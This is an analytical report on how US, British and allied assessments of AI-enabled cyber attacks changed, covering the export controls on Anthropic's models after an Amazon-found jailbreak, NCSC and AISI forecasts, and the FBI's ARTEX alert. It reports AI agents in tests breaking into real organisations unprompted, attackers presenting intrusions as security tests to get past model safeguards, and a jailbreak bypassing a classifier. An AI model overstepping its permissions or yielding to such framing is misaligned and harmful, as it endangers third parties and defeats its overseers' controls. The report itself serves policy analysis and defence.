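Anthropic ran the comparison itself while it was trying to get its most advanced models back on sale, so outside evidence matters. Moussouris supported Anthropic's conclusion in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, writing that other leading models would find the same bugs, but she did not report a test. In her earlier post, she mentioned that Amazon's researchers had also given their tasks to Mythos and Opus models, so Amazon's paper may contain part of an independent comparison. She did not give separate results for each model.

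Moussouris depended on Anthropic for access to the paper, but she is somewhat independent of the company. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), and she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Her description of Amazon's tests is good evidence that they were limited, but her prediction about other models is weaker evidence than a published test would be.

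### What changed before the controls ended

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, or filter, to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic's figures show that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

The 99% figure applies to one technique. Fewer than 10 in 1,000 attempts using it should get through, but the figure does not show how well the classifier would block a different one. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did rate the old safeguards so highly, its tests give reason to doubt the original alarm as well as to trust the new safeguards.

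When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the exploit demonstration. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the classifier hardly reduced what an attacker could get, because Opus 4.8 could do the same work. The classifier may have closed a real gap if the comparison is wrong, but then the officials had better grounds for their order than Anthropic admits.

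The drawback for defenders is easier to see. Moussouris complained that the organisations that most need help would get a weaker model for some of their defensive work, and that most of them would never qualify for Mythos 5. How much this matters depends on how often the filter interrupts legitimate work, and Anthropic gave no figure for that.

The reversal began on 26 June, when the government allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Bove's (2026) *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* puts their number at more than 100, including federal agencies. The filter cannot explain this first step. The government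 was evidently willing to let people it trusted use the model's full cyber capabilities, so its judgement of the threat depended heavily on who had access.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It promised to report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public, which gave it a strong reason to end the dispute.

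In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the restrictions after Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its present and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick publicly referred to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Diversion means the models reaching the wrong users, so he was describing a change in access and safeguards, and did not claim that the models had become less capable.

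The government's standard probably changed too. According to press reports, officials demanded safeguards during the suspension that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible. The new classifier does not meet that standard, and Anthropic still expected people to find jailbreaks.

Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that on the day of the order, an official also said the models must stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Better government defences would have been a good reason to lower the threat assessment, but the commitments reported from Lutnick's letter all concern what Anthropic would do.

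### Distrust that came before Fable 5

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Herrera and Nolan. If so, Amazon's finding cannot have persuaded the NSA to seek controls, though it may have persuaded others.

The same report described a quarrel over who could use Mythos. Officials approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic planned to add to Glasswing, then learned that about 50 others also had access, including a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over this, but a source close to the company says Anthropic cut off access without any such threat.

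Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that the *Post*'s sources were anonymous and that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the newspaper. This is a reason for caution, because the *Post*'s report moved some of the responsibility for the order away from Amazon. However, the White House's own account to Axios confirms that it was already unhappy about access to Mythos before Jassy's calls.

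A stronger claim about China is harder to assess. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The group may simply have been the Korean company, described differently. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. Without knowing who the group was or what it did, one can't treat the suspicion as a misuse incident.

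Worries about access explain some features of the order that the jailbreak does not. The jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards, and it revealed nothing new about Mythos 5, whose approved users already had most of the model's capabilities. Yet the order covered both. It also restricted users by nationality, although an American criminal could have used the bypass just as easily as a foreign one. (Nationality may be weaker evidence of motive than it looks. Trump's executive order of 2 June ruled out using its voluntary scheme to require licences, so export controls may have been the quickest legal tool that officials had.)

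Anthropic had also clashed with the Pentagon earlier in the year. It refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, because it objected to autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Defense Department then declared the company a "supply chain risk". In March, a federal judge found that nothing in the statute supported branding an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government, according to Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*.

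Sacks and a White House official both denied that this dispute had influenced the export controls. Their denials alone are weak evidence, since an official who had acted out of spite would be unlikely to admit it. But in June the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI did so. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the Pentagon, so hostility to Anthropic can't fully explain the government's caution. The Five Eyes alliance was also warning about advanced AI that month.

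Anthropic's manner towards officials seems to have mattered more than the contract. "They screwed us," one official told Axios. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. The source may have been excusing a hasty decision, but if the statement is accurate, Amazon's finding alone was not enough to prompt the order, and the government would have accepted the same model from a company that responded differently by phone.

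The process left little time to check the technical claims. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted, so outsiders had to work out the reasons from leaks and social media posts.

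On this evidence, Amazon's finding probably determined when the government acted. Existing distrust over access to Mythos helps explain why the government reacted so strongly. The evidence that the Pentagon dispute contributed is mostly circumstantial.

### How severe was the bypass?

On 30 June, Anthropic proposed a way to score jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic complained that AI developers had no common standard for deciding which findings to deal with first, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. The first two of the proposal's four criteria cover what an attacker gains, and the other two cover how soon the jailbreak could become a practical problem.

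The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 3, are invented to show how the criteria might apply to Amazon's technique if Anthropic's comparison is correct.

| Criterion | A high score means | Amazon's technique | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do far more than with existing tools | Older models produced the same results | 0 |
| Breadth | The technique works for many offensive tasks | It found some flaws and demonstrated one exploit | 1 |
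| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the output into an attack takes little work | Moussouris describes several manual steps | 1 |
| Discoverability | Other people can easily obtain the technique | It needed little specialist knowledge, and public accounts soon appeared | 3 |

Anthropic's post does not explain how to combine the four scores. Adding them gives 5 out of 12, which looks fairly serious. Multiplying them gives zero, which makes more sense here because a well-known trick that gives attackers nothing new is not much of a threat.

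An official who believed that the bypass gave access to the full abilities of Mythos might raise the capability gain from 0 to 3 and leave the other scores unchanged. The sum would then be 8 and the product 9 out of a possible 81. The two sides would disagree only about the capability gain, which they could test by trying the technique on harder targets.

Moussouris considered the researchers' requests normal ones for a defender to make, which is a good argument that blocking them does harm. But if such requests are normal, many people could come across the technique without looking for it, which raises its discoverability score.

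Such a framework might have slowed the argument on 12 June, but it would not have addressed all of officials' concerns. None of the four criteria covers who already has access to a model or whether the government trusts its developer. A hostile intelligence service could use Mythos 5 through a partner's account without bypassing any safeguards, even if a jailbreak scored zero.

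## How have British official assessments changed since 2024?

The views of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) are easier to trace than the reasons for the US order on Fable 5. The NCSC assessed the effect of AI on cyber attacks in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026, and many of its judgements use terms that stand for fixed ranges of probability.

### What the NCSC means by "likely"

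The terms come from a yardstick kept by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for British intelligence analysts.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

There are gaps between the ranges, so a change from "likely" to "highly likely" means a rise of at least five percentage points, and possibly as many as 35. Readers can also use the yardstick to check forecasts, but only as a group. If the NCSC calls 20 events unlikely, about five to seven of them should happen.

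Not every sentence follows the yardstick. The May 2025 assessment described "a risk" that AI developers would prioritise early release over security. NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, the press release published the same day, said they would "almost certainly" do so. On the yardstick, that means a probability of at least 95%, which the assessment had not claimed.

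### The three assessments compared

NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered about the next two years. The May 2025 assessment covered the period to 2027. The main forecasts in the 2026 annual review run to 2028, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* covers the review's account of attackers' methods, and ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* covers which states are using AI.

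| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for attackers, by task | Most help with phishing, researching targets and sorting stolen data; little with moving through a network | Attackers almost certainly already use AI for these tasks, and for simple malware and finding flaws | AI helps them choose targets, find weaknesses and write malicious code |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | AI likely to make existing methods more efficient, but highly likely to help only capable attackers | Highly likely to be the most significant development; almost certain to help exploit known flaws | Attackers can find and exploit old flaws on a scale that was "once unimaginable" |
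| Automation of whole attacks | No separate judgement; more advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | No new judgement reported |
| Who benefits | States with the most skill and data in advanced attacks; novices in phishing | Only highly capable states get the full benefit; most others adapt available models | China is best placed; Russian groups adapt open-source models |
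| Defence | AI will offset some of the threat | Remote chance that every defender has AI by 2027; almost certainly a divide between those who keep up and the rest | Defenders keep a "structural advantage", but only with investment |

The moving deadlines make the columns harder to compare. If an event has a constant 3% chance of happening each month, the chance that it happens within a year is about 31%, which the NCSC would call unlikely. The chance that it happens within 30 months is about 60%, which the NCSC would call likely. The wording would change even though the monthly risk stayed the same.

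The biggest change concerned software flaws. In January 2024, the NCSC expected that finding flaws and writing exploits would still depend on human experts in the near term. In May 2025, it expected AI to have its most significant effect on cyber security in this work.

Publicly known misuse does not explain the change, because by May 2025 AI companies had mostly reported that state groups used chatbots to save time, not to find new vulnerabilities. The NCSC does not say which evidence changed its view. It may have relied on classified intelligence or on the progress of the models.

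The 2024 assessment also rated how much uplift AI would give three classes of attacker, on a scale rising from "minimal" to "moderate", "uplift" and "significant uplift". It expected novices to get significant uplift in phishing and password theft, though from a low base. In malware and exploits, it expected moderate uplift for novices, minimal uplift for organised criminals and a "realistic possibility" of some uplift for highly capable states. The NCSC did not repeat these ratings in 2025, so readers cannot track how each task changed between the two assessments.

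One of the NCSC's ratings looks too low in hindsight. It expected that over the next two years AI would give even the most capable states minimal uplift in moving through a victim's network. Within that time, the Chinese state-sponsored group GTG-1002 was using Claude to do this. The case suggests at least one group got more than minimal help, although Anthropic, the only public source for it, did not measure how much.

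### The forecast about fully automated attacks

In May 2025, the NCSC judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely to be developed between then and 2027, which means a chance of roughly one in three on the probability yardstick it uses. It thought skilled people would have to stay involved, but that they would almost certainly keep trying to automate parts of an attack.

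The forecasts reported from the 2026 review concern AI-powered malware and the routine use of AI by states. Both could come true while people still directed every attack, so neither replaces the NCSC's 2025 judgement about how much of the work AI can do alone. The closest thing to an update came on 1 December 2026, when the agency's deputy technology chief said that the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) Zero Energy test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. His remark was about how well-defended a target AI can defeat, which is a different question from the one the NCSC judged in 2025.

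GTG-1002's campaign fell short of the event the NCSC described, because people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The criminals who stole login tokens from a software company's customers in 2026 came closer. Anthropic reports that AI agents did nearly all of the work in that case.

In AISI's tests, the models took over simulated networks by themselves, but AISI had given them a starting position inside or connected to the network, and nobody was defending it. An end-to-end attack would normally include gaining that initial access.

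During AISI's tests in July 2026, agents acted against real people and organisations without a human telling them to. But the NCSC's forecast was about what attackers would develop, and an accident in a test does not give attackers a method they can use on demand.

None of these cases is quite the event the NCSC called unlikely, but they make it look more probable than it did in May 2025. The assessment's wording is also ambiguous, since "to 2027" could mean the beginning or end of that year and "advanced" is not defined. If a working system in a laboratory counts as "development", AISI's results come close to meeting the description.

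Even a clear example would not show that the NCSC had been wrong to choose "unlikely", since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. If a rival forecaster had given the same event a 60% chance, its occurrence would favour the rival's forecast over the NCSC's by two to one. That would be a reason to trust the rival somewhat more next time, but it would not be enough to show who is the better forecaster.

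### How fast the models are improving

AISI has revised a different kind of estimate, and its reasons are public. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of tasks in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI defines the length of each task as the time a human expert needs to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's scores to calculate the length of task the model could complete 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

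In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks the best AI models could handle was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the best model can handle 16-minute tasks today, then at the slower rate the best model would handle 45-minute tasks in a year and eight-hour tasks in 39 months. At the faster rate, it would handle 94-minute tasks in a year and eight-hour tasks in 23 months.

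Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. Only six of AISI's tasks take a human eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them. The longest task takes a human 12 hours, so the tests cannot measure how much longer a task either model could complete. AISI did not know whether these results were the start of a faster trend or an isolated jump.

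Leaving out any single model shifts the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. But AISI's post does not give the period covered by the eight-month estimate, so part of the revision could come from a different starting date.

AISI also limited models to 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text they read and write) per task. The results therefore understate what the newest models can do, but without the limit these models succeed so often that AISI could not calculate a length.

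These estimates depend only on how models perform in tests, so no misuse incident could have changed them. Publicity may still have influenced when people heard about them. AISI made the 4.7-month estimate internally in February, and British ministers cited its work in an open letter to business leaders in April, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The ministers gave the doubling time as four months, which would mean eightfold growth in a year, compared with about sixfold at 4.7 months. They also applied the figure to "AI capabilities", although AISI had measured only the length of certain cyber tasks.

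AISI's view of Mythos Preview changed partly because the model itself changed. When AISI tested a newer version, the success rate on the simulated company network rose from three in 10 to six in 10.

### Old weaknesses and new attacks

The NCSC mainly argued in November 2026 that AI had revealed old weaknesses rather than created them. At the launch of the review, its chief executive, Richard Horne, denied that AI had "invented new ways to attack us" and blamed organisations that had relied on "tech on the cheap", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*.

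Most of this message predates the incidents of 2025 and 2026. ITPro's *NCSC* quotes the 2023 review in which the agency expected AI to amplify existing threats more than create new ones in the short term. The 2024 and 2025 assessments contain the same judgement. By 2026 the NCSC was putting much more emphasis on the failings of the organisations under attack.

The NCSC's own casework supports the message. None of the AI use it observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack, and even state-linked intruders often got in through flaws for which a fix was already available. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways. This is weaker support, because one of the four, the exploitation of public-facing applications, includes flaws that an AI model has just found as well as flaws known for ten years.

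The NCSC's own assessments also include an exception, because in May 2025 it described AI systems inside companies as an additional route for attackers. Even if AI has not given attackers new ways into older systems, companies that install it give them a new target. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI system will read.

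The incident figures do not show a rise. The NCSC gave support in 337 cases in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 of them as nationally significant. It counted 429 incidents the year before, 204 of them nationally significant, according to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology research office. If the NCSC counted the same way in both years, all incidents fell by 21% and nationally significant ones by 61%.

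Other statements are hard to reconcile with such a steep fall. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* reports that Horne called the number of incidents "fairly steady" in April 2026, two-thirds of the way through the year in question. Two months later, he said the NCSC had managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it between January and May, according to Computer Weekly. That is 40 a month, but the year's 337 cases of all kinds average only 28 a month. The NCSC may have used different definitions, or the 200 incidents may cover a longer period. Either way, the fall is poor evidence that attacks have become rarer or less serious.

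Horne nevertheless warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin reports that officials base this warning on the number of flaws that software makers are fixing. Large suppliers now fix hundreds in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. Experts have not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

The number of fixes is direct evidence that defenders are finding more flaws. It points to more attacks only if owners are slow to install the fixes or attackers are finding a similar number of unfixed flaws, both of which are plausible. The lack of a rise so far could mean that attackers need more time, that the fixes are working, or that attackers can still rely on old flaws. Horne's warning is specific enough to check during 2027, provided the NCSC keeps its definitions the same.

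### "Likely" or "highly likely"?

Accounts of the review differ on how likely it considered one of its most widely reported forecasts. According to techUK, the NCSC expects that AI-powered malware will "likely" feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. (In a ransomware attack, criminals lock up a victim's files or systems and demand payment.) Martin and Infosecurity Magazine both quote the NCSC's term as "highly likely", which also appears in Eastern Eye and in a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*.

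"Highly likely" is almost certainly the NCSC's wording, since two of these accounts quote it directly and techUK was summarising. The forecast probability is therefore 80–90%, not 55–75%. The headline of the agency's press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), leaves out the probability and describes the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

In a June lecture described in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Horne said attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. That forecast requires attacks at scale, while a single ransomware attack would fulfil the one made in November, so November's "highly likely" is not a more pessimistic version of the June forecast.

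None of these accounts defines AI-powered malware, and the definition also affects how easily the November forecast could be met. An otherwise ordinary attack would qualify if a model only has to help write the code, but far fewer attacks would qualify if the malware has to use a model while it runs, like the programs Google described in November 2025.

### Which changes followed incidents?

AISI based its shorter doubling time on tests. The ministers' letter of April 2026 cited those tests and was at least partly based on them. Incidents more visibly influenced the NCSC's language in November. In October 2026, attackers tampered with refrigeration controls at French supermarkets and raised the temperature in some units above 50°C. Eastern Eye reports that the NCSC cited such attacks as a warning to owners of connected equipment, and Horne spoke of a time when "food isn't on shelves".

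Eastern Eye does not mention any use of AI in the supermarket attacks. The attacks were evidence about exposure, but Horne used the image in a speech largely about AI, so listeners could easily have thought the attacks showed what AI can do.

The NCSC's current reporting on Russia also comes from observing attackers. ITPro describes Russian groups that retrain open-source models for their own intelligence needs instead of building models from scratch. In 2025, the NCSC had predicted that most groups outside the most capable states would adapt existing models, so the observation extends the prediction to groups linked to a major power. It is evidence about access to models and does not require a new assessment of what they can do.

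The causes of several other changes are unknown, including the new view of software flaws in 2025 and the ransomware forecast in 2026. GTG-1002 and AISI's tests may each have contributed to the forecast, but the accounts of the review do not link it to either.

The claim that defenders have a structural advantage is the hardest to trace to any event. The NCSC argues that defenders own their systems, so they can monitor and change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. This was also true in January 2024, when the NCSC expected defensive uses of AI to offset the threat but said more work was needed to understand how far. By November 2026, the government had committed £60 million to Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents, and £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities. This gave the NCSC a new reason to stress what defenders could gain, whether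 or not it also had new evidence.

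## How have US and allied assessments changed?

Changes in the US intelligence agencies' views on AI and cyber attacks are harder to follow than those of Britain's NCSC, which has written whole papers on the subject. The US agencies cover it in a yearly report that also deals with missiles, drug smuggling and terrorism. Much of the new evidence in 2026 came instead from an FBI warning about ARTEX, a free tool that lets AI models carry out most stages of a break-in.

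### The Annual Threat Assessments

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, publishes their joint threat assessment each year. Its *2024 intelligence community annual threat assessment* (2024) lists "AI-generated computer viruses" among the possible unintended consequences of progress in AI, alongside deepfakes and new chemical weapons. The passage does not discuss who might make such viruses or how likely they are.

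The section on cyber crime says that newcomers need less technical skill than before. It attributes this to cheap, anonymous online infrastructure and ransomware profits, and doesn't mention AI. The NCSC, by contrast, had already rated how much AI would help three classes of attacker with each of several tasks. The American agencies may have been less worried or simply had less space.

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the three editions and reports that the 2025 edition paid more attention to Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, especially against drones, and to China's plan to become the most influential AI power by 2030. Its summary of that edition does not mention hacking with AI.

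By March 2026, AI had become a major theme of the US intelligence community's Annual Threat Assessment. Defense One describes AI as a force that shapes each of the older threats. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, presented the new edition to the Senate on 18 March. In prepared remarks published in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she forecast that AI "will likely accelerate the threats in the cyber domain" and that both attackers and defenders would use it to work faster and more effectively.

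In two years, officials went from describing AI-assisted hacking as a hypothetical side effect to forecasting it and citing a real case. Much more capable models came out during that time, so the change does not show that officials had reconsidered the same capability. Gabbard also did not judge whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

### The case that Gabbard chose

Gabbard gave one example of AI in a cyber attack, saying that in August 2025 "cyber actors" had used an AI tool to extort organisations including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. She did not name the tool or the attackers, but the description fits the "vibe hacking" case that Anthropic published that month.

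According to Anthropic (2025), Claude helped decide which data to steal in that case, used the victims' financial records to set ransom amounts, and designed alarming ransom notes. If Gabbard meant this case, she was relying on a misuse incident that an AI company had made public seven months earlier.

Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025 that GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group, used Claude in a hacking campaign, but she did not mention this. Timing cannot explain the omission, because ODNI (2026) used information available up to 14 March. The campaign also seems the better example for an intelligence service, since a state sponsored it and AI did more of the work. The Independent's *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China* reported that researchers considered it the first known case of AI directing a largely automated hacking campaign.

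Gabbard may have left out the campaign that Anthropic attributed to China because the extortion of hospitals is easier to explain in one sentence. American agencies may also have been unable to confirm Anthropic's attribution, or may have confirmed it in ways they wanted to keep secret. In the same remarks, Gabbard praised President Trump's diplomacy with China, so a new accusation against China might have been unwelcome. No public evidence favours one explanation over the others, and the omission is weak evidence that the agencies thought the campaign unimportant.

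Defense One called the August extortion "China-run", but that claim does not appear in Gabbard's prepared text. She may have departed from her text, or the reporter may have merged Anthropic's two cases into one. The extortion would be evidence about a state's intentions only if China, rather than ordinary criminals, ran it.

Outside readers disagreed about how much the 2026 edition should have said. The National Interest (2026) praised its analysis of cyber threats but complained that it hedged on specific operations adversaries were already carrying out. In reply, OODA Loop's *why restraint defines the 2026 threat assessment* argued that a public report based on a lot of classified information probably can't go into more detail. That is a fair defence, but the public still can't tell whether a vague sentence reflects secrecy or a lack of evidence.

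### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026, the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a more urgent joint statement on advanced AI and cyber security. They warned that the timeline was "not years, it is months", but gave little evidence for this. The statement covered attack and defence equally, and most of its advice was familiar.

The forecast sounds more precise than Gabbard's, but it is hardly easier to check. If familiar attacks became twice as fast by Christmas, readers could disagree about whether the warning had come true, because some might have expected a new kind of attack. The agencies recommended familiar precautions, which would be less useful against an entirely new method. This suggests that they mainly expected familiar attacks to become faster.

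Without the evidence, outsiders also can't tell what prompted the statement's urgency. British tests had shown rapid progress since the spring, which would have justified it. But the statement also came ten days after the US imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5, when officials were already paying unusual attention to AI. The five countries' endorsements of the forecast should not count as five independent estimates, since the allies share intelligence and agreed on one text.

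In August, the chief information officer of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency cited the AI labs' summer incidents as evidence of the danger. In one of them, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, during a test, although nobody had told them to.

Like AISI's accident in July, the attack was better evidence about containment than about what hostile states could do, because those states would often have to use a less capable model and work without a lab's computing power.

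The US cyber security agency CISA has shortened its deadline for repairing serious flaws. This is more informative than another warning because a deadline commits people to act. It also addresses the part of the problem that system owners control, since faster repairs leave attackers less time to use a flaw.

However, Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* mentions official warnings that rushed repairs can cause outages. CISA's decision to shorten the deadline therefore implies that it considers slow repairs the greater danger. It doesn't imply that CISA expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders, because an agency that thought AI was finding many more flaws for defenders would also want owners to install the repairs sooner.

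### What the FBI reported about ARTEX

A Chinese engineer released ARTEX in the summer of 2026 to help organisations defend themselves, and hackers adapted it for attacks. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to one or more outside models, which explore a target's network, look for weaknesses, break in and copy data.

On 13 November, the FBI warned that various attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against banks, government bodies, hospitals, energy companies and others. The fullest account of the alert, The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), reports that some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attackers had stolen personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They had also compromised customers of the backup service ConnectWise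 Cloud Backup, which opened the way to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts.

Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, were the most common choice on the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. The FBI attributed this to the models' abilities, low price and lack of visible safeguards when a user presents an attack as a security test. GTG-1002 had presented its attack to Claude in much the same way a year earlier.

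The developer took down the original code on 8 October after reports of abuse, and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. By then other people had copies, and a commercial version was also circulating. In early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet.

The FBI thought the true number of installations was probably higher than 1,600, because a careful attacker would hide the console. But there may be fewer attackers than consoles, since one group may run dozens, and some may belong to companies that use ARTEX on their own networks, as its developer intended, or to researchers studying it.

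Private companies had watched some of the attacks. According to The Vanguard USA, the security firm CrowdStrike attributed about 140 break-ins over 11 days to a Chinese group it calls Vapor Panda. Amazon's decoy systems, which exist only to attract attackers, recorded ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. Amazon had moderate confidence that several separate groups linked to China were responsible.

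In the largest campaign that Amazon saw, attackers stole the keys that customers use to pay for AI models. They used the stolen keys to run ARTEX, which looked for more keys. Such a scheme grows if each stolen key yields, on average, more than one new key before its owner cancels it. At an average of 1.2, a single key leads to about six after ten rounds, while at 0.8 the scheme soon ends unless the attackers add their own money. Amazon called the operation "self-sustaining", which suggests an average of at least one.

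### Who linked ARTEX to the agency breaches?

On 4 December, the *New York Times*, citing US officials, reported that hackers linked to China had probably used ARTEX to help break into computer systems connected to US government agencies. Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* distinguishes this claim from the government's public statements. The FBI's November alert did not connect ARTEX to any of the agency breaches or blame China for them.

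The affected systems also varied. One was an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information, and an official told the Associated Press that no classified material was involved and that the CIA had resolved the problem. The others were the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces use, and systems at the Agriculture Department. Gulf News clearly ties ARTEX to the FBI and Agriculture cases but is less clear about the CIA one. Investigators had not established whether the intruders obtained anything particularly sensitive.

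The next day the FBI issued a new warning that attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns against several sectors, "including government and law enforcement", since at least October. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not name the agencies or the attackers. The warning is compatible with the *Times* report but does not confirm it.

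| Source | Claim | Link between ARTEX and the agency breaches |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, 13 November | Various attackers have used ARTEX since at least August | None stated |
| Microsoft, separately | A China-aligned group used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations | None established |
| CISA, early December | It has responded to "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools | Federal civilian agencies are among the victims |
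| US officials, through the *New York Times*, 4 December | Hackers linked to China probably broke into agency systems | Stated, but with no public evidence |
| FBI, 5 December | AI-enabled campaigns have targeted government and law enforcement since October | None stated |
| Chinese embassy | The accusations are "politically motivated disinformation" | China denies that its hackers were involved |

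China's denial is weak evidence by itself, since Beijing routinely rejects such accusations. ARTEX's Chinese origin and its users' preference for Chinese models are also weak evidence, because anyone can download the tool and connect it to DeepSeek. Microsoft's and Amazon's findings make Chinese involvement more plausible, since they show that groups linked to China were using the tool around the time of the intrusion. They do not show which group, if any, entered the FBI's database.

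President Trump neither confirmed nor disputed the reports in detail. "We spy on China, they spy on us," he told Fox News. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the reported intrusions "a call to action" and argued that job cuts had weakened CISA, which had also gone almost two years without a Senate-confirmed leader. If he is right, the agencies may have become easier to break into for reasons unrelated to AI.

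### What ARTEX adds to earlier assessments

ARTEX is mainly evidence that attackers are using a known capability at scale. According to Hindustan Times' summary of the *New York Times* report, the tool typically makes repeated attempts to exploit known flaws that its targets have not fixed. In May 2025 the NCSC had said it was almost certain that AI would help attackers exploit such flaws. The automation was not new either. GTG-1002 had already used it in its campaign, and Anthropic had reported free imitations of the group's framework in September 2026.

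Attackers can produce an alarming number of break-ins just by trying more targets. Suppose that 1% of organisations have left a certain flaw open. A team that can try 1,000 organisations in 11 days will break into about ten. If a tool lets them try 14,000 in the same time, the team will break into about 140, the number CrowdStrike reported, without finding a new flaw or defeating a well-defended network. To tell whether the tool also made each attempt more likely to succeed, one would need to know how many organisations Vapor Panda tried.

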